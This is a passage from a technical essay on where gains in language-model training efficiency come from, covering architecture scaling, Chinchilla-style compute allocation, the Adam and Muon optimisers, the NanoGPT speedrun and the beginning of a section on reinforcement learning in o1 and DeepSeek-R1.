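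The statistical fit is tight, so the larger worry is whether the LSTMs were as good as they could have been. Gundlach and colleagues used a recipe from 2017 and improved on it by switching off dropout, which cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also confirmed that two layers did worse than one. But they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. The LSTM may also have done worse because its correction signal ran back over only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage.

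According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, earlier experiments gave mixed results. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper scaling line for transformers than for LSTMs in speech. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in how transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids improved with more data.

The translation results allow a rough check at a larger scale. The fitted lines, extended to the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP used by the smaller transformer of 2017, predict a gain of about 150. The German result is consistent with this prediction, since an LSTM ensemble with 55 times the transformer's compute still lost. In French, however, a single LSTM system with about 42 times the compute won comfortably. This result suggests that the extrapolated numbers are in the upper region of what is plausible, but it doesn't refute them, because translation differs from predicting web text and the smaller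 transformer may have been too small for the French data. It seems fairly likely that the gain grew with compute, but the figure of many thousands is a guess, because nobody has trained the LSTMs needed to check it.

### Did the chips pick the winner?

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held back deep networks for decades, since ordinary processors handle large matrix multiplications poorly. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

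The success of one architecture can make it harder for new ones to catch on. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's TPUs, which specialise in matrix multiplication. When Hooker wrote, designing a new generation of chips cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers preferred to serve models that already had customers.

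The transformer's replacement of the LSTM fits Hooker's description of the hardware lottery well, though Hooker doesn't discuss it. Vaswani and colleagues chose their way of scoring tokens partly because it could use highly optimised code for matrix multiplication, unlike an older method that needed a similar amount of computation in theory. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that the lottery now protects transformers. As chips become more specialised for them, alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token, may look worse than they are.

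Judging by the operation counts, the transformer was probably a better design as well as a better match for the chips. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, not training time, and the transformer was still 6.3 times more efficient at small scale, on short passages where its direct access to distant tokens helps least. The hardware lottery may also have affected the count indirectly, since an architecture that trains quickly attracts more people to tune it. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

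*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on research in the age of large language models, argues that researchers can in turn shape hardware. It recommends writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which creates a market for them. This is easier for an idea that already shows promise on a small scale.

### Candidates for another such change

Mixture-of-experts models are the most established candidate. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights of a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. With 64 experts and two in use per token, a layer can hold 32 times as many expert weights as it uses on any one token. Only the weights in use count towards N in the formula C ≈ 6ND.

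Mixture of experts is older than the transformer. One system in the 2017 translation comparison added experts to an LSTM and scored 26.0 BLEU on English-to-German translation, using slightly less compute than GNMT, which scored 24.6.

Gundlach and colleagues reviewed others' comparisons rather than training mixture-of-experts models themselves, and estimated that these models improve compute efficiency by at most a factor of 2. Riquelme and colleagues (2021) found a gain of slightly less than 2 for image models. Li and colleagues (2025) reported that their model approached the performance of ordinary models trained with twice the compute. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) found a factor of 3, but did not compare models at their best balance of size and data. A constant factor of 2 is valuable on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is far less than the gain from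 replacing LSTMs with transformers. More recent methods of increasing the number of experts may produce a gain that grows with compute, but the revised version of Gundlach and colleagues' study leaves that question to later work.

State-space models such as Mamba, which appeared in 2023, go back to a running memory but get rid of the waiting. In simplified form, they update the memory by

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ,

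where a and b depend on the current token but, unlike an LSTM's gates, not on the previous memory. The chip can therefore merge two updates into one before it knows the memory they start from:

h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

A parallel scan merges neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, so it processes 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Linear attention reaches a similar design by starting from the transformer. It removes the exponential from the attention formula, so the network can keep a running sum of the products of keys and values instead of revisiting earlier tokens.

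In both designs, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The tradeoff is a memory of fixed size, which can't hold every detail of a long document. Hybrids therefore keep full attention in some layers, often about one in four, and use one of these designs in the rest.

The formula above gives an upper limit on the compute these designs can save, assuming that the layers replacing full attention learn equally well and that their memory requires no compute. With a width of 4,096 and texts of 4,096 tokens, removing all the compute for attention would save less than 8 percent of the training compute. With texts of a million tokens, a hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers would need about 3.5 times less compute than a model with full attention in every layer, and a model with none would need 21 times less. The case for these designs is therefore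 strongest for long documents, long chains of reasoning, and running the finished model. For training on short texts, reducing attention compute alone can't repeat the gains from the switch to transformers after 2017.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, performs competitively with transformers, using compute that grows linearly with text length. If so, the LSTM's running memory was not the problem, and part of the enormous gap that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate is specific to the 2017 LSTM, since they left out later versions. But competitive performance only puts xLSTM on roughly the same scaling line as the transformer. An architecture would need a clearly steeper line for its lead to grow with every new generation of chips.

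Such a line might be hard to recognise. A hypothetical architecture's loss might fall as C^(−0.100) instead of the transformer's C^(−0.093), but the architecture might be only half as efficient at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a scale that a university group can afford to test. Its relative efficiency would improve by about 19 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would break even at around 10²² FLOP. Anyone who judged it by the small experiment would have rejected it. Fitting the slopes carefully could reveal its promise earlier, but the difference between the two exponents is small enough for a badly chosen step size to hide it. Developers with plenty of compute for experiments are thus much better placed to find the next transformer, even if the idea takes no compute to write down.

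## GPT-3 and Chinchilla: dividing compute between model and data

A developer with a transformer and a fixed number of chips has to decide how large to make the model. The formula C ≈ 6ND doesn't settle this, because doubling the parameters and halving the training tokens uses the same compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended very large models, and other developers followed their advice for two years. Researchers at DeepMind then showed that these models were much too large for the compute spent on them. Developers could correct the mistake with existing hardware and architectures by training smaller models on much more text.

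### Why bigger models looked best

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along smooth power laws. With plenty of data and training time, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, as changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent.

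Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and training text. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model was 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They summed this up as "Big models may be more important than big data." Larger models learned more from each token, so it was more efficient to train a large model and stop well before it had finished learning.

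GPT-3 followed from this analysis. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all its weights on every token. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input. Loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, which seemed to confirm the recipe. The GPT-3 series couldn't show whether adding text would have helped more than adding parameters, because all eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens.

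If the recipe was right, compute was the obvious limit, because a hundredfold increase in compute would have needed only 3.5 times as much text, or about a trillion tokens. Brown and colleagues already had about 500 billion tokens after filtering, and GPT-3 was trained on less than half of the web pages in that dataset. Other developers also used their compute to train larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

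Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other. Their recipe added training text so slowly as compute increased that, at some point, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published four months later, was trained with about a third of that compute.

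### Three ways to find the balance

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

They first trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and picked out, for every amount of compute, the run with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large reads too little text, so the losses form a valley with the best size at the bottom. This gave an exponent of 0.49. Finally they fitted a formula to all the runs:

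L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

As in the simpler scaling law, E is the floor, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite training. To find the best division, one substitutes D = C/(6N) and sets the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, one percent more parameters would reduce the loss by the same amount as one percent more text. The best model size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the Chinchilla paper reported an exponent of 0.46. All three estimates of this exponent are close to one half, so model and data should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*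 (2025) calculates that the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to B ≈ 2.85A when α and β are both about 0.35.

One can apply the rule to GPT-3. Its training took

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Setting D = 20N turns the formula into C = 120N², so N = √(3.15 × 10²³/120), or about 51 billion parameters, and D is about a trillion tokens. (The approximation 6ND is accurate enough here, since when Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations individually for six models, the totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.) A model with 175 billion parameters would have been the right size for a budget about 12 times as large.

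### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. MMLU, the benchmark in the last column, consists of exam-like questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
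| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |

Chinchilla also scored higher than Gopher on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks (65.1 versus 54.4 percent), and on a reading test written for high-school students (82.3 versus 71.6 percent). It did worse than Gopher on 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

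The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a better optimiser and stored its weights more precisely, and these changes clearly helped in a test on a smaller model. It was also trained on more text, which was more likely to include test material, though Hoffmann and colleagues thought this less of a concern for MMLU. There were also only two runs at this scale. Still, a model a quarter of the size would normally do much worse, so the extra text must have made a large difference.

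According to the fitted formula, Chinchilla's gain over Gopher came from training on more data. With the published constants, Gopher's loss includes a penalty of 0.05 for its limited size and 0.25 for its limited training data, while Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have about the same loss as Chinchilla.

By the same formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with a quarter to a third of the compute, and GPT-3's with a third to a half, depending on how one rounds the exponents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a larger gain from rebalancing, nearly tenfold. It assumes a developer who follows the 2020 formula exactly, which at GPT-3's budget would have meant at least 300 billion parameters.

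### Where the first estimate went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the schedule of step sizes had skewed the earlier results. Steps usually get smaller towards the end of training, which lowers the loss, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run. In short runs the steps had hardly shrunk by the end, so these runs looked worse than they should have.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the old result, getting exponents of 0.84 and 0.86 on two datasets. The original exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size reduced it to 0.73. They then removed the suspected causes one after another.

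The 2020 analysis left out the computation in the model's last layer, which turns its internal signals into predictions. This omitted about 10 percent of the computation in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent to about 0.70.

The next problem was the warm-up, an initial period in which the steps gradually get larger. Every model had the same warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was about as long as the whole training run should have been. These models needed extra text to finish it. Shortening the warm-up for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60.

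Hoffmann's team had thought it essential to match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, but this correction only lowered the exponent to 0.57. Porian and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by tuning the learning rate, the batch size and one other optimiser setting for each model size, which gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.52 without any learning-rate decay.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) supports the part about how compute was counted. It used the 2022 formula to simulate losses at the model sizes used in 2020. The 2020 form of the law fitted these losses better when the compute count excluded embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the difference between the 2020 and 2022 results to extrapolation from early, unfinished training. But Porian and colleagues also took losses from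 partway through their runs in their final setup, and they got the 2022 result.

The errors mattered most for the smallest models, but they skewed the fitted line and therefore its predictions for the largest. Finding the right exponent didn't require enormous runs. The largest compute budget in Porian and colleagues' experiments was less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's, although they had the advantage of knowing which answer they were trying to explain.

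The exact ratio is less certain than the exponent. For a model with a trillion parameters, the first of the three 2022 methods gives 21 tokens per parameter and the third gives 94. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, questions the third method's estimates and confidence intervals. The reported range for its exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455, looks implausibly narrow for about 400 runs. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the penalty terms to another fitted power. The algebra of the best division stays the same, but the fitted constants change, and at frontier scale the recommended ratio differs from the 2022 formula's by a factor of 100. The 20-to-1 rule is therefore a reasonable summary of training runs up to about Chinchilla's size but may be a poor guide for much larger ones.

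### Training past the optimum

Developers now routinely train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule advises. The rule minimises the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance, but a popular model may use more compute answering its users than it used in training. Brown and colleagues had already listed the cost of running GPT-3 among its limitations.

Suppose that both exponents are 0.35 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. A model half the best size then needs 2.5 times as much text to reach the same loss, so training it takes 25 percent more compute. But it uses half as much compute for every token it later reads or writes. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so total compute is 6ND + 2NT, where T is the number of tokens the model processes after training. The smaller model uses less total compute once T exceeds 1.5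 times the number of tokens on which the larger one trained. For the 51-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, that would be about 1.5 trillion tokens.

Training compute rises quickly as the model shrinks further. A model a quarter of the best size needs 16 times as much text and four times the compute, and below about a seventh of the best size, no amount of text makes up for the smaller size.

Some developers have gone nearly that far. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion, or about 290 and 890 tokens per parameter, respectively. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. If the formula above holds that far out, training Llama 3 8B took about five times as much compute as training a balanced model to the same loss, which would have required 34 billion parameters.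 But Llama 3 8B takes about a quarter as much compute to run as that larger model would.

The case for small models is stronger when a system uses more compute per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that overtraining helps when a model makes many attempts at the same problem, because a smaller model saves compute on every attempt. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that models can still improve beyond 10,000 training tokens per parameter.

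### From chips to text

Under the 2022 result, a hundredfold increase in compute requires 10 times as much text, up from 3.5 times under the old recipe. Training a balanced GPT-3 would have required going through its entire filtered collection twice. Chinchilla's training already went through its main collection of web pages 1.24 times and through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens. They called for larger datasets but expected these to help only if the text was high quality.

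Developers seem to have responded by training on more text. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so the balanced recipe requires text to grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Training past the optimum increases the demand further. By the estimate above, Llama 3 8B was trained on more than 20 times as much text as its balanced equivalent would have been. The supply of human-written text can't keep up with this growth in demand.

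## Adam and Muon: how much a better optimiser saves

A developer who is running out of text can try to make the model learn more from each token, for example by using a better optimiser. For about a decade, nearly everyone who trained language models used Adam or its close relative AdamW. Muon, published in 2024, has become a serious rival. One company claimed that Muon halves the compute needed for training. Tests with more careful tuning found smaller savings and gave conflicting results on whether the savings last as models grow.

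### From gradient descent to Adam

The simplest optimiser is gradient descent, which moves each weight w against its gradient g:

w ← w − ηg.

Gradient descent multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate η to get the size of its step. Suppose weight A has a gradient of 1 at every step, while weight B keeps overshooting, so its gradient alternates between 10 and −10. Each step moves B ten times as far as A, but B only goes back and forth while A moves forward. A smaller η would shrink B's swings but also slow A down.

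Momentum uses a running average m of past gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, followed by w ← w − ηm.

With β at 0.9, B's gradients mostly cancel, and its average swings between about 0.5 and −0.5. A's average stays at 1. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, also averages the squared gradients and divides by the square root of the result:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², followed by w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε).

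The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Since √v is 1 for A and 10 for B, A now moves by η at each step and B by 0.05η. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that none grows too large.

### What Muon does to a matrix

Adam rescales each weight separately, although the weights of a layer form a matrix that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced an optimiser that makes use of this structure. It accumulates the gradient matrices G in a momentum matrix M and then orthogonalises M. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) writes the rule with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input directions V, output directions U and a list of strengths Σ, the singular values:

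M ← μM + G, M = UΣVᵀ, W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Leaving out Σ sets every strength to 1. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that the momentum matrix is

M = [5 4; 4 5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying M by the input (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). Plain momentum would therefore change the layer's response to the sum of its inputs nine times as much as its response to their difference. If the gradients have been steady, Adam divides each entry by its own size and gets [1 1; 1 1]. This matrix turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the layer learns nothing about the difference. Muon's update is [1 0; 0 1], which changes both responses equally.

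Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, a few rounds of matrix multiplication that apply the polynomial

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

to every singular value. In the example, Muon first scales the singular values 9 and 1 down to about 0.99 and 0.11. Five rounds turn these into 0.70 and 0.75, which is close enough to equal. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tried ten rounds and got more accurate matrices but no better models.

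Muon is usually thought to work because it stops a few strong directions from dominating each update. Liu and colleagues found some support for this. In over 90 percent of weight matrices, the singular values were more evenly spread after training with Muon than with AdamW. But *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates with random or inverted singular values work just as well, so making the directions equally strong may not be what matters.

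The extra multiplications add little running time when each step processes a lot of text. Jordan and colleagues put the increase at less than 3 percent. In small experiments the increase can be much larger. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. But AdamW did better on the language models when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's update took up more than half of that time.

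### The claim of a twofold saving

Jordan and colleagues originally claimed that models trained with Muon learned over 30 percent more from each example. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, claimed a larger gain. They trained models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a scaling law for each optimiser, and found that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. They tuned AdamW's settings and reused them for Muon, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Muon.

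In their fits, the loss falls as C^(−0.054) with AdamW and as C^(−0.052) with Muon, so AdamW's line is slightly steeper. By the formula for scale-dependent gains, Muon's advantage then shrinks by about 8 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. A twofold gain would fall to 1.3-fold after five such increases. This extrapolation is weak because the experiments covered only a 16-fold range of compute, but it gives no reason to expect the gain to grow.

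Moonshot also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters twice, once with each optimiser. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version solved 37.2 percent of the problems in a programming test, compared with 29.3 percent for the AdamW version. Their MMLU scores were almost the same, at 60.4 and 60.2 percent, and the AdamW version did better on another reasoning test. Moonshot measured these scores partway through training, before the learning rate had fallen to its final value.

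### How a weak baseline inflates a speed-up

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many such claims came from comparisons with badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. When they changed only the learning rate in that recipe, Wen and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model about twice as fast. If a new optimiser is 1.2 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, it will appear 2.4 times as fast when compared with AdamW running at half its possible speed.

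Small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a 40 percent change in estimated compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can easily change loss by 2 percent.

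Wen and colleagues therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately, for several model sizes and amounts of text. They changed one setting at a time, kept whichever value gave the lowest loss, and repeated this until no change helped much. They compared the models only at the end of training, since the ranking of the optimisers can change as the learning rate falls. They calculated each speed-up by working out how much text AdamW would have needed to reach the other optimiser's loss.

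The best optimisers, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices, but none came close to a twofold speed-up. The largest was about 1.4 times, on models with 130 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters it fell to about 1.1 times, and average benchmark scores were nearly the same (67.0 percent for Muon and 67.2 percent for AdamW). A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

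Improvements to Muon are open to the same criticism. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a new way of setting Muon's weight decay and found that about 90 percent of its advantage in small models disappeared once the ordinary version was tuned as carefully. But the remaining advantage grew from about 10 to 21 percent of the original gap as the number of active parameters increased eightfold. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2026) tested Muon on a much simpler mathematical problem and found that it did not consistently beat a tuned AdamW.

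### Tuning a small model for a large one

Tuning every model separately soon takes too much compute, since thirty trial runs of a large model use thirty times the compute of training it once. A model a tenth the size needs only a tenth as much text to keep size and data in balance, so training it takes a hundredth of the compute, and thirty trials take less than a third of the compute of one full run. Small trials only help if the best settings for the large model can be worked out from the best settings for the small one. Hyperparameter transfer is a set of rules for doing this.

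The rules follow from requiring that one training step change a layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of d inputs of typical size 1. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate, η, and the effects of these changes tend to add up, so the unit's output changes by about ηd. If the layer's width doubles, η has to be halved. Muon's update to a square matrix has singular values of 1 before it is multiplied by η, so the vector of output changes is at most η times as long as the input vector. Each output then typically changes by at most about η at any width, and the learning rate can stay the same.

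Qiu and colleagues derived scaling rules for the settings of several optimisers and tested them on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon and two related methods, SOAP and Shampoo, kept an advantage of about 1.4 times over well-tuned AdamW throughout that range. With the wrong scaling rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. The shrinking gains in Wen and colleagues' tests may therefore be partly due to poorly chosen settings. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW.

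This is probably the best reason to think that optimiser gains persist at scale, but it rests on models far smaller than the leading ones. Transfer is also inexact, because Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate still changes with model width for some optimisers unless one adds further corrections. They also found that the best model size for a given amount of compute is larger with these optimisers, so a new optimiser can change the best balance between parameters and training text.

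### Larger models in 2026

The largest controlled comparison is Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active on each token. The largest runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW in a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. With equal batch sizes, Muon scored 82.5 percent on mathematics tests and AdamW scored 79.7 percent, but the two were level on programming. In the larger model, Muon with double the batch size did better than AdamW on programming (63.5 versus 59.0 percent) and worse on mathematics (80.8 versus 84.0 percent).

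These results contradict the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at a few billion parameters, although the models and the amounts of text were different. They don't show how much compute Muon saved. Khona and colleagues also used Moonshot's method of matching the typical size of the updates instead of tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser. Qiu and colleagues consider that method incorrect for scaling, so Muon may be able to do better than it did in these tests.

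Several developers have adopted Muon for large models anyway. Moonshot used a variant to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon, and that Kimi K2's training on 15.5 trillion tokens had no sudden jumps in loss. The machine-learning library PyTorch now includes Muon. Companies are unlikely to risk an expensive training run on an optimiser they expect to fail, but a gain of 1.1 times would be enough to justify the switch, so adoption doesn't show that the gain is large.

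### Seventy-seven small improvements

Muon became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model started out as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and contestants may change almost anything about how they train it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the record from 45 minutes in 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. By March 2026, the record was 1 minute 26 seconds.

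That is a 31-fold speed-up from 77 successive records, so the average record cut the time by only about 4 percent. Each entry has to beat the whole previous program, so the total already accounts for overlap between improvements. By one classification of the records, straightforward changes and moderate adaptations produced a speed-up of about 21-fold. For example, switching to a newly released software library for attention saved about as much as many research papers claim for their methods. Deeper ideas, including Muon, contributed a further factor of 1.5.

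Much of the early progress came from adopting methods that developers of large models already used, such as better ways of marking token positions. Those gains had held up at scale before the contest began. Muon was used in the contest first and in large models later. There is little evidence on whether most of the other tricks work at scale, since contestants chose them for one small model on one machine. Some also shorten training without reducing the number of operations, for instance by using less precise arithmetic or faster code. Counted in operations, progress on GPT-2 since 2019 has been only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, according to two estimates.

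The contest also suggests that much of this work is routine enough to automate. When the company Prime Intellect set AI agents to work on the speedrun, the agents were very good at tuning and at combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

### Using more chips at once

An optimiser that works well with bigger batches can also relieve a hardware limit without reducing the number of operations. In most large training runs, many chips each process part of a batch, combine their gradients and then take one step together. A bigger batch can be split across more chips. A run on a trillion tokens takes 40,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens and 20,000 with batches of 50 million. With twice as many chips, the run with bigger batches can finish in about half the time.

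Beyond some batch size, however, averaging over more examples hardly improves the step, so the extra compute is wasted. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse at large batch sizes, while Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. They changed the learning rate by a fixed rule as the batches grew, so better tuning might improve AdamW's results somewhat. Even so, the ability to use larger batches looks more useful to a company with a huge cluster than a 10 percent saving in operations.

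Communication limits how far one can spread out the chips. Suppose two data centres train a 70-billion-parameter model together, and at every step they send 140 gigabytes of gradients over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The transfer takes about 11 seconds. If computing the step takes 10 seconds, the chips sit idle more than half the time.

Low-communication training would let each site take many steps with its own copy of the model before the sites combine their changes. If they combined them every 100 steps, the transfer would take only about 1 percent of the time. A developer could then train one model in several places, each with its own power supply, instead of finding a single site large enough for all the chips. Training would still need at least as many operations, and might need more if the copies diverged and improved less with each step.

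Muon complicates this somewhat because it needs whole matrices, which developers usually split across chips. Liu and colleagues estimated that their implementation sends up to 25 percent more data between chips than AdamW does. *Dion* (2025) notes that in a run on the scale of Llama 3 405B, Muon should in theory add 0.5 percent to the computation, but existing software makes many chips repeat the same work. Dividing that work among the chips would avoid the repetition but require more communication.

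### What a breakthrough would have to deliver

Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so compute growth matches a 1.1-fold optimiser gain in about three weeks, a 1.4-fold gain in about two and a half months, and a twofold gain in about five months. Developers will welcome any of these gains, and could use the saved compute for experiments. But a one-time gain of constant size has no lasting effect on which resource is scarce.

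A better optimiser would have a larger effect if its gain grew with compute, as the transformer's seems to. For a twofold gain to become tenfold over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, the exponent in Moonshot's fit would have to rise from 0.054 to about 0.062. Moonshot measured 0.052 for Muon. Wen and colleagues saw the advantage shrink with model size and Qiu and colleagues saw it stay constant, so neither found a gain that grows.

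A new optimiser could also make it possible to train models that couldn't be trained before, as normalisation and residual connections did for very deep networks. That could revive architectures that researchers have rejected, or allow training to use many more chips. The closest example so far is Muon's tolerance for large batches, which make it easier to spread training across more chips. But most of the language tests used transformers, which researchers spent years refining with Adam. Those tests would probably have missed an optimiser whose main benefit was to make a different architecture work.

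Wen and colleagues' results are promising in one respect: the speed-up rose with the amount of text per parameter, even though it fell with model size. SOAP overtook Muon when small models trained on 8 to 16 times the Chinchilla amount of text, and developers now train many models well past the Chinchilla amount. But the speed-up still stayed below 1.5 times, and none of these tests combined a large model with a high ratio of text to parameters.

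## o1 and DeepSeek-R1: a change of learning algorithm

With a better optimiser, a model still learns by predicting text that people wrote. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that had also practised on problems and learned from whether its answers were right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how to train it. DeepSeek's main practice run used only a few percent as much compute as pretraining, the long first round of learning from text, but it raised the model's performance in competition mathematics from mediocre to excellent.

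Next-word prediction and reinforcement learning give a model different training signals, even on the same problem. Suppose a textbook prints a problem with a solution of 500 tokens. Next-word prediction corrects the model at every token, but it teaches the model to write like the textbook, which usually leaves out the author's false starts and checks. Reinforcement learning needs only the final answer. The model writes its own solution, and a program compares the last line with the correct result and scores the whole attempt 1 or 0. Any solution that reaches the correct answer is rewarded, including solutions that no textbook contains. The drawback is that each attempt yields at most one bit of information, whether it is 500 tokens long or 10,000.

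### One training step

DeepSeek's procedure is called group relative policy optimisation, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer's reward r with those of the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

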